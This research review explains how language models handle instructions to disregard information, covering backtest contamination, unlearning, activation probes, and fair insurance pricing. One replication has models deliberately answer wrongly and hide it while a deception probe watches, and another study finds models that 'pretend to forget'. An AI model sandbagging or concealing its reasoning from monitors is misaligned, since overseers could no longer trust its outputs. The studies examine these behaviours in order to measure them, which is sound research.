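Telling GPT-5 that it was a past date nearly eliminated its claims to know the outcome but hardly changed its accuracy. For example, it denied knowing Intel's share price at the end of January 2021 but chose the correct figure, $55.51. When told that it was 31 December 2020, it again denied knowing the price and "predicted" $55.51. One such answer could be luck, but GPT-5 was right 75% of the time on facts from the period its training data covered, even when it said it didn't know, compared with 33% for later facts.

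These denials may be honest, because a model might remember a price too faintly to recall it but well enough to recognise it among four options. This fits the results for share prices, where GPT-5 chose correctly 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of the prices. Even a faint memory improves a forecast, though, so a backtest restricted to facts that GPT-5 said it didn't know would still be contaminated.

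The date had less effect here than in Li and colleagues' experiment, where the limit removed about half the advantage. The wording may explain part of the difference, because Qian and colleagues told the models to assume a date and answer as they would have then, but did not explicitly tell them to disregard later knowledge.

Models may contain some of the information they would need to obey a date limit. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a small Llama model on six sets of facts, one after another. From its activations they could tell with about 90% accuracy whether it had learned about something early or late. With further training, the model could report the stage with about 80% accuracy. But a model may read about a 2021 event before a 1990 one, so knowing when it learned each fact wouldn't be enough.

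Developers' published cutoffs don't solve the problem either. Llama 3.3 70B has an official cutoff of December 2023, but Qian and colleagues found that its accuracy fell to chance on questions about dates after mid-2021, though its responses still indicated knowledge up to early 2023. Starting a test after an official cutoff that is too late wastes usable questions but doesn't contaminate the test. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) directly measures where a model's knowledge ends, using 200 new financial questions for every month since January 2023 to find the month when accuracy finishes falling to a lower level. A forecaster can start the test after that month, with some margin for error.

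### Training a model only on the past

The alternative to telling a model to ignore information from after a given date is to train one without it. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, built ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series of small models with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. None of them could name the winner of a presidential election held after its cutoff. This is a simple check, and an ordinary model given a date instruction might also pass it, but it would almost certainly still hold the information.

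This approach makes the models much less capable. He et al. compared their models' answers with those of Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a model of similar size trained on about 31 times as much text. An automatic judge chose the 1999 model's answers 12.6% of the time and the 2024 model's 16.8%, where 50% would mean equal quality.

This makes it hard to measure how much hindsight helps ordinary models. In a test of trading on company news, ChronoGPT's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, was 0.95, compared with 1.76 for an ordinary model. He and colleagues conclude that at least 54% of the apparent predictive power doesn't depend on knowing the future. The rest could come from hindsight or the ordinary model's greater ability.

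Comparing models from the same family reduces this problem. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models of equal size on equal amounts of text, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each model rated company headlines from the year after its cutoff as good, bad or neutral for the share price. The 2024 model then rated the headlines from every year, including those whose consequences might have appeared in its training text.

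A one-standard-deviation improvement in the earlier models' ratings was associated with a rise of 0.283 percentage points in the next day's return, compared with 0.330 for the 2024 model. The 2024 model also had a higher Sharpe ratio, 3.65 against 3.20.

Yan and colleagues report a much larger "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points. They tested whether the difference between the two sets of ratings predicted returns after controlling for the earlier model's rating. Hindsight could produce this result, but so could two models without hindsight that made mistakes on different headlines, since each model's ratings would then add information to the other's. The rise from 28.3 to 33.0 is probably a better guide to how much hindsight helps models this small. Larger models may have memorized more and benefit more.

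Yan and colleagues' models perform about as well as other models of their size, but they score only 23 to 26% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, which is about what guessing would achieve. When Qian and colleagues tried date-limited models on their financial facts, accuracy was close to chance for facts from both before and after the cutoffs. These models lack information about events after their cutoffs, but they also contain very little about earlier ones. They can help estimate how much hindsight inflates a result, but a backtest of one is weak evidence of how a leading model would perform.

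### Forgetting a fact but still using it when given

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a trained model through unlearning, which changes the weights so that the model no longer recalls chosen facts, such as someone's private details or the text of a copyrighted book. But the same person may later paste those details into a prompt and ask for help with them. The developer then wants to build a restriction on use into the weights, so that the model doesn't recall a fact unaided but uses it normally when the prompt supplies it.

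In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary unlearning damages a model's ability to use forgotten information when the prompt supplies it. They taught two small models, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-8B, facts about invented authors, then tried six methods of making them forget some of these facts. They tested the models on questions about the forgotten authors, both from memory and with the answer included in the prompt.

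All six unlearning methods made the models worse at using the answer supplied in the prompt. Gemma's scores fell by 15.5% to 100%. In one example, the prompt asked how an author born in Kuwait brought his native country into his French writing, and it included the answer. After one of the methods had been applied, Gemma only repeated the syllable "den".

This happens because most of these methods penalise the model for giving the correct answer, or disrupt the activations associated with it. Nothing in that training distinguishes recalling the answer from reading it in the prompt, so the penalty affects both. One method, UNDIAL, trains the model towards a different answer instead of only penalising the correct one. It did less damage to the model's ability to read the answer from the prompt, but left more of the fact in memory.

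Peng and colleagues' solution adds a third goal to the training. In simplified notation, training minimises

−a × F + b × R + c × K

where F is the model's error on the facts it should forget and R is its error on everything it should retain. Because F has a minus sign, training increases that error. K measures how far the model's answers have moved from the original model's when the prompt supplies the forgotten fact. More exactly, it is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next word, which is zero when they are identical. The numbers a, b and c set the importance of each goal.

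Another language model assigned the scores in the table, which range from 0 to 1. A low score when the tested model answers from memory means it has forgotten the fact, and a high score when the prompt contains the answer means it can still use the fact.

| Model and method | From memory: ordinary, with third goal | Answer in prompt: ordinary, with third goal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, NPO | 0.19, 0.25 | 0.81, 0.98 |
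| Gemma, RMU | 0.00, 0.01 | 0.00, 0.99 |
| Gemma, UNDIAL | 0.39, 0.38 | 0.82, 0.98 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.14, 0.20 | 0.84, 0.95 |
| Qwen, RMU | 0.00, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.97 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.38, 0.39 | 0.97, 0.98 |

Adding the third goal almost completely restored the use of supplied facts. It slightly weakened forgetting with NPO, which trains a model to avoid its old answers, and had little effect on forgetting with the other two methods. The improvement is partly to be expected, because training and testing used the same questions and passages. The third goal also helped when Peng and colleagues hid the answer in longer or contradictory text, although scores were lower.

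A score of zero from memory also doesn't show that a decision was blinded, because the model may still answer differently than it would have if it had never learned the fact. A model never trained on the Kuwaiti author would probably invent a plausible name for him. After RMU, which disrupts activations, Gemma instead answered with strings such as "Author Kuwait author author", even with the third goal.

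The task is even larger for forecasters. Peng and colleagues had a list of the facts to remove, each with a question and an answer. Someone who wants a model to forget everything after January 2023 would first have to list all of it, including the consequences of events, such as a postponed Olympics.

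## What happens inside a model told to ignore something

Unlearning changes a model's weights, whereas an instruction to disregard information only adds words to the context, so any effect it has must come through the activations. Researchers can record these activations to check whether the information fades after the instruction or remains there while the model avoids using it, which nobody can yet check in a juror told to disregard evidence.

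### Reading a concept from activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and processes each token in a series of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). The model holds several thousand numbers for each token, and each layer adds to their values. Early on, these numbers reflect little more than the token itself. By the last layer, they determine which token the model will produce next.

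A concept such as aquariums doesn't usually have a number of its own. It corresponds to a pattern across many numbers, which in geometric terms is a direction. To find the direction, researchers often train a probe, which is a very simple classifier. They collect texts that express the concept and similar texts that don't, record the activations h for each text, and choose coefficients w and a constant b so that

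probe score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for texts with the concept and close to 0 for the others. The term w·h multiplies each activation by its own coefficient and adds up the results, and w·h + b is the probe's estimate, in log-odds, that the concept is present. A good probe also works on texts that played no part in its training.

A concept vector does a similar job without a classifier. Researchers ask the model to "Tell me about aquariums", record the activations just before it answers, and subtract the average activations for the same request about other words. The remainder is a vector v that stands for aquariums. To see how strongly some other activations h express the concept, they compute the cosine similarity:

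cos(h, v) = (h·v) / (|h| |v|)

This is 1 if h and v point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

A high score on either measure shows that information about the concept is present, but the model may not be using it. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the answer changes. Measuring the effect of an instruction also requires the same two comparisons as a jury experiment, one with a prompt that never mentions the concept and one with a prompt that mentions it without saying what to do about it.

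### Copying a sentence while not thinking about aquariums

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which tested nine Claude models, from the Claude 3 generation to Claude Opus 4.1. Lindsey told each model to write a given sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The model writes the same sentence either way, so a difference in its activations at the words of that sentence can't come from the text itself.

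About two-thirds of the way through Opus 4.1's layers, the activations were much more similar to the aquariums vector when the prompt said to think about aquariums than when it said not to. The similarity was still slightly above zero when the prompt said not to. Results varied a lot between words and sentences, but on average every model showed the difference, and most represented the forbidden word more strongly than words the prompt hadn't mentioned.

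The difference between the two instructions appeared in the second half of the layers and shrank near the end. In the Claude 3 models, the concept was still detectable in the last layer, where the model selects its next token, but in newer models such as Opus 4.1 it had faded by then. Lindsey compares the older pattern to an impulse to say the word and describes the newer one as silent.

Offering the model a reward for thinking about aquariums had much the same effect as telling it to. Remarks such as "I don't often think about aquariums" had little or no effect compared with their positive versions. So a negative word near "aquariums" doesn't seem to be enough, and the sentence has to concern what the model itself should do.

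Models therefore distinguish a prohibition from an invitation. But both of the main prompts name aquariums in an instruction, so comparing them can't show whether the prohibition makes a model represent the concept less strongly than a passing mention would.

A 2026 replication used the same words and sentences with 14 openly available models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, ranging from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion weights. All of them represented the concept more strongly than the baseline when told to think about it. When told not to, they represented it at close to the baseline level, though often slightly above it. Size made no clear difference. If even the smallest model can do this, the ability probably doesn't require anything as complex as monitoring one's own thoughts.

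Lindsey had already suggested a simpler mechanism. When a model processes a token, a step called attention sets how much information it draws from each earlier token. "Think about aquariums" may tag some of the text as especially worth attending to, and a prohibition may do the opposite. Reducing attention without eliminating it would leave a residue like the one in these experiments. Unlike Wegner's theory of thought suppression, this account needs no separate process that keeps checking for the forbidden thought. The replication is consistent with Lindsey's account, but nobody has traced the attention steps to confirm it.

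An unrelated word is probably easy to turn down, since the model doesn't need it to copy the sentence. The replication also tested a concept the model was using, deception. Two Qwen3 models had to answer some questions wrongly on purpose and hide it, while a probe measured signs of deception. Telling the models that deception was irrelevant to the task, or that they should suppress their deception signal, did not make the probe work any worse.

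### Calling something irrelevant and forbidding the thought

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, included the prompt that only mentions the concept. They also read activations with a different tool, which they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how small changes in the activations affect the model's tendency to say each word in its vocabulary, immediately or later, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. The lens converts new activations into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say.

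In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top word on the list was "orange" in a range of layers. When the side task was to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared on the list, followed in later layers by "seven", though the copied sentence showed no sign of either side task.

The researchers then counted how often a concept reached the top of the list anywhere in the copied text. For two kinds of side task, holding a word in mind and doing arithmetic, the wordings compared as follows:

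| What the prompt did | How often the concept reached the top |
|---|---|
| Never mentioned it | Almost never |
| Called it irrelevant to the task | Sometimes, but much less often than after a bare mention |
| Said "whatever you do, do not think about" it | About as often as after a bare mention |
| Mentioned it with no instruction | On most trials |
| Said to concentrate on it | Slightly more often than after a bare mention |

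Telling the model "do not think about" a concept had almost no effect, leaving a share close to 1 on the scale used for the jury experiments. Calling the concept irrelevant left a share between 0 and 1. This pattern did not appear in another task, counting the characters in a line of text, perhaps because that task was harder to do and to describe.

If religion isn't in a loan file, the instruction "ignore the applicant's religion" should be compared with no mention at all, because it could introduce a concept that would otherwise have been absent. If the file already includes the applicant's religion, the instruction should be compared with a bare mention, and calling religion irrelevant may help. But a loan decision is a much harder case than copying a sentence about a painting, because the permitted and forbidden facts describe the same person. The advantage of "irrelevant" may also be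 specific to Claude or to this way of reading activations. In the replication in open models, which used concept vectors, these wordings gave no more control than plain "think" and "don't think".

With some prompts, suppression failed almost every time, and other words appeared alongside the forbidden concept. Gurnee and colleagues told a model not to think about each of 40 concepts while copying a sentence. Words beginning with "fail" came near the top of the list in 93% of trials, and "damn" did in 82%. Before the model was trained as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither "damn" nor the "fail" words appeared in either version when the model was told to think about the concept.

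The researchers tentatively interpret this as a trace of the model assessing its own thinking, but they note that they haven't shown that the failure causes these words to appear. The instruction alone might cause them, since people who write about trying not to think of something usually write about failing.

### Needing a concept in order to avoid it

Another of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments suggests that some of what remains of a forbidden concept may be there because the model is obeying the instruction, rather than because the instruction failed. The researchers wrote sentences that imply something without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model had to name either the country the sentence described or a different one. The researchers kept the 63 items that the model handled well under both instructions, then removed the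 implied concept, here France, from its activations.

Removing France from the later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction, as expected if those layers prepare the next word. Removing it from earlier layers, roughly 40% to 55% of the way through, barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it wrongly say "France" about five times as often when the task was to name a different country. Removing a different country from the same layers had a significantly smaller effect.

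The model seems to use an early representation of France to avoid saying "France", since it can't exclude a country without identifying it. An instruction to ignore gender may work similarly, because the model has to recognise which words in a loan file are about gender before it can set them aside. A probe that still detects gender would then be poor evidence that the instruction had failed, because the activations could contain gender even if the model made the same decision as it would with gender removed from the file.

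### Forbidden words that stay readable

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) examines both activations and output. The study used 17 concepts, including white bears, knives and passwords, and 136 short writing tasks. A task such as "Describe an arctic environment" appeared alone, with a request to include a white bear, or with a ban on mentioning one. Another version banned "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" without naming it, and another banned something unrelated, such as flowers.

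The table gives average probe scores for three models. The middle column uses the ban that describes the concept without naming it.

| Model | Concept absent | Concept forbidden | Concept requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

In every model, a thought is strongest when the prompt mentions it, weaker when the prompt says to suppress it, and weakest when it is absent from the prompt. In a true rebound, forbidding a thought would make it stronger than simply mentioning it. Despite their paper's title, Ramnauth and Scassellati say they did not consistently find this.

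There were exceptions in the early layers. In Llama's layer 3, for instance, the probe score at the last token of the prompt was 0.67 with a ban and 0.37 with a request. The probe was probably just detecting the word "bear", because "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept and "Include white bear in the description" does not.

The main scores have a related weakness: they average over all the tokens, apparently including the prompt, so a high score partly reflects the prompt's description of a white bear. Lindsey and Gurnee and colleagues avoided this by reading activations only while the model copied an unrelated sentence. The probe results show that a ban doesn't erase the concept, but they are weak evidence of how far it spreads into the model's other work.

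The text the models wrote is more informative about that. Llama named the concept in 48% of outputs when asked to include it, in 10% when the prompt never mentioned it, and in none when the prompt banned it. The zero is misleading because the researchers excluded outputs that broke the ban. The comparison includes 375 of a possible 408 texts written under the direct ban. If the other 33 all named the concept, the ban reduced mentions only from 10% to 8%.

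The remaining texts were still slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than texts from prompts that never mentioned it. The average similarity score rose from 0.273 to 0.285, or 0.23 standard deviations. Asking for the concept raised the score by about ten times as much. Texts written under an unrelated ban scored 0.297. For example, descriptions of the Arctic were apparently closer in meaning to white bears when the prompt banned flowers than when it banned white bears. The increase may therefore be a side effect of adding any ban to the prompt, rather than a sign that the forbidden concept was leaking into the writing.

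### Looking for a rebound under distraction

Wegner's theory predicts a rebound mainly when people are distracted, and copying a sentence may not be very distracting. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) added distraction by putting up to 1,024 tokens of other text after an instruction not to mention something. A typical prompt asked for text about farm animals, said not to mention sheep, and continued with related sentences, neutral filler or repetition. They then measured the probability that the next word would be "sheep". They tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, and report that rebound appears immediately after the instruction and is strongest when the added text is related.

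Their main measure doesn't show a rebound in Wegner's sense. In simplified form, it is

rebound = log₂ p(forbidden word) − average log₂ p(forbidden word) after the longest distractions

A positive value means the forbidden word is more probable now than it is a long way after the ban. But a word that has just appeared in a text is often more likely to appear again soon, whether or not it was banned. Separating a rebound from ordinary repetition would require a prompt that mentions sheep without banning the word, and the paper describes no such prompt. Its neutral version leaves out the ban altogether.

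In eight of the nine models, the measured rebound also fell to half its peak within the first quarter of the range of distraction lengths, whereas the theory predicts that more distraction should make suppression fail more often. GPT-OSS-20B showed almost no rebound or the reverse effect. Five of the models, including GPT-2, had not been trained to follow instructions, so there is little reason to expect "do not mention" to affect them much.

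The paper's more useful result comes from disabling the attention heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct one at a time. These heads are the components that carry out the attention step. Most made little difference to the probability of the forbidden word, but a few lowered it and a few raised it, with the strongest effects of both kinds in the middle layers. So a single prompt can set off opposing processes, and the answer depends on the balance between them.

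### Where the instruction takes effect

If a forbidden concept can remain in the activations without appearing in the answer, something later in the processing has to keep it out. Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, looked for where this happens in Llama 2 and Mistral models they had trained to "forget" on request. A special marker in the prompt identified what to forget. When asked where the Eiffel Tower is, the model should answer "forgot" if the marker named Paris, but still answer "Paris" if it named Japan. After training, the smaller Llama model said "forgot" for 85% of the questions that called for it and answered 80% of the others correctly.

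The researchers then used a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from an earlier layer to show what the model would output if it stopped there. The middle layers favoured "Paris" even when the marker was an instruction to forget it, and "forgot" overtook it only in the last layer. They conclude that language models "pretend to forget".

This may accurately describe some of their examples, but the general evidence is thin. Their score for how often the correct answer ranks first in the layers ranged from 0 to 0.42 across models, training methods and question sets. It was often below 0.1 for the questions most like the training data, so there was frequently no hidden answer to see. In the illustrated example, "Paris" also appears at an earlier token than "forgot", which makes it less clear that one replaced the other.

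A blinded model would not say "forgot", because a model must recognise the answer to say "forgot" only when the marker matches it. Training a model this way teaches it to withhold information, which is a different skill from deciding without it.

Ignoring works differently when the model has another answer available. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement such as "The capital of France is London" and then asked for the capital. They instructed the models either to ignore the context, which makes "Paris" correct, or to use only the context, which makes "London" correct. After training on this task, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B answered both versions of a question correctly 85% to 95% of the time.

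To find where Llama selects a source, the researchers ran it on both prompts and copied the attention outputs from one run into the other. Copying them in layers 12 to 16, out of 32, was enough to switch the answer from "London" to "Paris" or back. But the answer drawn from the context had a low probability until about layer 24. The model therefore seems to select the source first and retrieve the answer afterwards, well before the last layer.

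They then looked for a single direction in layer 16 that carries the choice. If u is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the edit is

new h = h − (u·h)u + c·u

This edit replaces the activations' existing component along u with a fixed amount, c, and leaves everything else unchanged. Setting c to −6 makes the model answer from its weights, and setting it to +6 makes it answer from the context. With the written instruction deleted from the prompt, the model got 83% of pairs right using this edit alone, compared with 95% using the instruction.

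The direction seems to exist even without the extra training. The ordinary version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had never practised the task, got 73% of pairs right when researchers set the direction by hand, considerably more than with the written instruction. Similar directions worked in Gemma and Mistral. Versions of Llama did better the further apart the two instructions put their activations along this direction (a correlation of 0.91). Researchers have also edited activations to reduce bias, but their aim there is to remove a fact's influence rather than to choose between two sources.

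That difference probably explains much of the success. "Paris" is already in the weights, and the model would have given that answer without the false statement, so choosing it produces the blinded decision. A model told to ignore an applicant's gender has no such answer stored and would have to work out what it would have decided without knowing the gender. Minder and colleagues found a similar limit even in their own task, where models were generally better at following the context when it stated the answer outright than when it changed one step of a calculation.

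Newer models can also ignore a false document when they have their own answer, though not equally well. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 100 factual questions, such as who directed a particular film, and showed them a sentence with the wrong answer. When the prompt said to rely only on the document, all five gave the document's answer essentially every time. When it said to use their own knowledge instead, they still gave the document's answer at these rates:

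| Model | Followed the document anyway |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 71% |

The instruction worked better for facts the models probably knew well. Claude followed the document on 12% of questions about the most obscure subjects and on none about the most popular ones. For DeepSeek, the figures were 77% and 39%. This pattern fits the idea that a model needs a strong alternative answer to ignore a document. But the prompt also warned that the document might contain errors, so the models had a reason to doubt it as well as an instruction to ignore it. The experiment can't show how much each contributed.

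### Giving a number away by avoiding it

A model told to keep a number secret does not have the answers it would have given if it had never seen the number. Those answers would occasionally include the number by chance. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that models told to protect a number tend to avoid it even in unrelated work, which can make the number guessable although the model never states it. More emphatic confidentiality instructions made the problem worse for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but made little difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which avoided the number almost completely whatever the wording. An output check that searches for the number would not detect the problem in any of these cases.

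## Why deleting a fact does not stop its use

Deleting an arbitrary secret number is safer than telling a model to ignore it, because a model that never receives the number can neither state it nor give it away by avoiding it. An applicant's sex or race is harder to delete, because the rest of the file usually contains information about it.

Fairness through unawareness is the policy of leaving a protected attribute, such as sex or race, out of the inputs and treating the result as fair. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) made an early and influential criticism of this policy, which they called "fairness through blindness", in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They were concerned with online advertising, where a company may hold months or years of a person's browsing history, which can reveal the person's group even if no single entry does. They cite a 2009 study of Facebook users that used the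 preferences of a man's male friends to predict whether he was interested in men, so deleting his own stated preference would not have hidden it.

Some lenders have deliberately used addresses as proxies in redlining, refusing services to whole neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or not white. But a proxy can have the same effect when nobody intends it or knows about it. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness* that deleting an attribute can itself introduce unfairness, because a model sometimes needs the attribute to interpret the other facts correctly.

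### Three prices for the same car

The mechanism is easiest to see in insurance, where a price is an estimate of an average cost. European Union law bars insurers from pricing on sex directly or indirectly, as Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023) explain in *Insurance Pricing*. The same researchers had already defined both kinds of discrimination mathematically in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (2022).

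Let x stand for the facts an insurer may use and d for the protected attribute. Write μ(x, d) for the average cost of customers who have both. The most accurate price is then

full price = μ(x, d)

This price depends openly on d. An insurer that leaves d out charges the average cost of everyone with the same x. Those customers differ in d, and P(d | x) is the share of them who have each value of it. Their average cost is therefore

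unaware price = Σ μ(x, d) P(d | x)

where the sum runs over the possible values of d. This equation is exact, because the average of a mixed group is always the average of its parts, weighted by their sizes. But P(d | x) is also the best available guess about d for someone who knows only x. Nobody has to ask the insurer's model to make that guess. It enters the price because the past costs of customers with facts x already reflect who those customers were.

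Lindholm and colleagues' remedy replaces those weights with fixed ones:

discrimination-free price = Σ μ(x, d) P*(d)

The weights P*(d) are the same for every customer, so learning x no longer changes how much weight each group's costs receive. An obvious choice for the weights is each group's share of all customers.

In an invented market, groups A and B each make up half the customers, and half of all customers drive sports cars while the rest drive family cars. Members of A cost the insurer 200 a year and members of B cost 100, whatever they drive. Group A drives 80% of the sports cars and 20% of the family cars. The unaware price for a sports car is 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 100 = 180, and for a family car it is 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 120. If the insurer instead gives each group a fixed weight of one half, the price is 150 for either car.

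| | Sports car | Family car |
|---|---|---|
| Full price, group A | 200 | 200 |
| Full price, group B | 100 | 100 |
| Unaware price | 180 | 120 |
| Discrimination-free price | 150 | 150 |

The car has no effect on cost, yet the unaware insurer charges 60 more for a sports car because its driver is probably in group A. A member of B with a sports car pays 180 for a risk of 100, while a member of A with a family car pays 120 for a risk of 200. On average, A pays 168 and B pays 132, so deleting group membership reduced the gap between the groups from 100 to 36. More permitted facts would widen it again. If those facts identified almost everyone's group, the unaware price would almost equal the full price.

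The unaware price is also a blinded decision, so a model could follow a disregard instruction perfectly and still charge 180 and 120. Also removing the influence that comes through the car requires a different standard.

### Why the insurer needs to know the group

To arrive at 150, the insurer had to know what each group costs, which requires records that include the group. Suppose that in a second market, unlike the one above, the car affects the cost and the group doesn't. Any sports car driver there has an 80% chance of costing 200, any family car driver has a 20% chance, and the rest cost 100. If the insurer records only cars and costs, its records look the same in both markets, with 80% of sports cars and 20% of family cars costing 200. But the discrimination-free price is 150 for everyone in the first market, and 180 for sports cars and 120 for family cars in the second, so no calculation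 from those records could give the right price in both.

Deletion is sometimes enough. If both groups drove the same mix of cars, the insurer could not infer the group from the car, and the unaware and discrimination-free prices would be equal. They are also equal when the group does not affect cost once the car is known. But the insurer would normally need data on the group to check whether either condition holds. It could also ignore the car and charge everyone 150, but where sports cars really are riskier, this would discard a legitimate reason to charge their drivers more.

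Many facts affect a customer's cost and are also a proxy for another fact. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026) simulate an insurance market in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, where smoking adds 100 to a customer's cost and being a woman adds 120 at most ages. Women are 80% of the smokers and, by implication, 30% of the non-smokers. An unaware insurer, which sets prices without using sex, would charge smokers 160 more than non-smokers, 100 for smoking and 60 because a smoker is more likely to be a woman. Between the ages of 20 and 40, when being a woman adds 320, the difference would be 260. The discrimination-free difference is 100 at every age. Deleting smoking from the file would remove the unwanted 60, but it would also remove the 100 for smoking itself.

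The insurer needs data on sex only while it builds the pricing formula. The finished formula uses only x, so customers don't have to state their sex to get a quote. This is in effect a limiting instruction for data, because the insurer may use sex to work out the prices but not to choose which price a customer gets. A law that barred the use of sex in either step would leave the insurer with the unaware price.

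A language model has no table of average costs, but a user could imitate the calculation by writing each value of the attribute into the same file in turn, running the model on each version, and averaging the resulting probabilities with fixed weights. The stated value should largely replace the model's own guess, although a first name that suggests a different group might still affect the answer.

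### Building the rule from incomplete or scrambled records

Insurers often don't have the records this method needs, because customers may not want to give their ethnicity and the law may restrict who can ask for it. *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to use records that lack the attribute for some customers. The researchers trained a neural network that takes only the permitted facts and produces a separate price for each group. The insurer then averages these prices with fixed weights. The network also learns to predict which group a customer belongs to when the customer hasn't stated it.

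They tested the network on synthetic data. When every record was complete, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network. When many records lacked the attribute, it did much better than an ordinary network trained only on the complete ones. The method trains a model to guess the attribute so that the guess can be kept out of the price, so a rule that banned all such guessing would ban this remedy too.

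Zhang and colleagues consider an insurer that can't see the attribute. The insurer sends the permitted facts and the costs to a trusted third party, which holds a scrambled version of the attribute and calculates the prices. The scrambling uses randomised response, a survey technique from 1965. Each customer's recorded group is correct with probability π, so a single record is only weak evidence of that customer's actual group.

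Averages over many records still contain the information. Suppose π is 0.8 in the car market. Of the customers recorded as A, 80% really belong to A, and their average cost is 180. The customers recorded as B cost 120 on average. If a and b are the true average costs of the two groups, then

0.8a + 0.2b = 180
0.2a + 0.8b = 120

and the solution is a = 200 and b = 100. The third party can do the same for each type of car, after allowing for the different mix of drivers.

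This privacy makes the estimate less precise. To recover the true difference between the groups, the third party has to divide the recorded difference, here 60, by 2π − 1, which is 0.6. This also multiplies any chance error in the 60 by about 1.7. The factor is 1.25 when π is 0.9 and 2.5 when π is 0.7, and at 0.5 the records contain no information about the group. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, accuracy likewise fell slightly between 0.9 and 0.8 and more sharply between 0.8 and 0.7. If nobody knows π, the third party can estimate it from customers whose other facts make their group certain. Estimating π too low did more damage than estimating it too high.

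The equations only work if the errors are random. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their method could also handle mistakes in what customers report about themselves, but people who misstate their ethnicity probably don't do so at random. If the customers who expect to pay more are the ones who misreport, the equations can't correct the resulting errors in the recorded averages.

### What the discrimination-free price gives up

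The most obvious drawback is lower accuracy. In the car market, the full price always matches a customer's expected cost. The unaware price has a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) of 40, and the discrimination-free price has an error of 50. The rule's extra error is partly intended, since the unaware price was more accurate only because it contained a guess about the group.

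An insurer may still be unable to afford to charge 150 for both kinds of car. If a competitor keeps charging unaware prices, it can insure family cars for 120 and attract their owners. The first insurer is left with sports cars, which cost 180 on average to insure but bring in 150. Economists call this adverse selection, and *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the questions that need more study. Applying the rule to every insurer would stop this undercutting, though customers who find 150 too much might buy less insurance.

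The choice of P* also matters. In the car market, weights of one half happened to cover the insurer's costs. Suppose members of A cost 300 in sports cars and 200 in family cars, while members of B cost 100 in either. The average cost is 190, but equal weights give prices of 200 and 150, and the insurer loses 15 per customer. Giving A a weight of 60% raises the prices to 220 and 160, which covers the costs exactly. Lindholm and colleagues allow weights to be set for this purpose. But A isn't 60% of the customers, so the weights no longer describe the market, and the price increase is twice as large for sports cars as for family cars.

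Weights based on population shares depend on which population is chosen, and an insurer's customers may differ from the public that a regulator wants to protect. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, show that this choice can change both the measured effect on each group and which surcharges and rebates cancel out. For example, adding 30 to the premium for a sports car and taking 30 off the premium for a family car balances out if half the population drives each. If 60% drive sports cars and 40% drive family cars, the changes raise an average of 6 more per person.

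Insurers usually sort customers into price classes, and a regulator may want those classes to contain similar mixes of protected groups. Hansen and colleagues also prove that beyond a certain degree of similarity, insurers cannot charge every customer the cost of their own risk.

A different objection applies when a permitted fact itself affects cost. Suppose sports cars cost 200 and family cars 100, whoever drives them. All three formulas then give prices of 200 and 100. Group A, which drives most of the sports cars, pays 180 on average, and B pays 120. This gap of 60 is larger than the 36 that deletion left in the original market, even though the prices no longer depend on a guess about anyone's group. The discrimination-free formula removes that guess, but it doesn't make groups with different risks pay the same.

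In their discussion paper, Lindholm and colleagues construct a similar case, in which a permitted fact determines the price and the protected attribute adds nothing. The price fails three common tests of group fairness: it is related to group overall, it is related to group among people with the same actual cost, and actual cost is related to group among people who pay the same price. Lindholm and colleagues argue that requiring prices to be unrelated to group would let one insurer use a fact that another couldn't, just because their customers differed.

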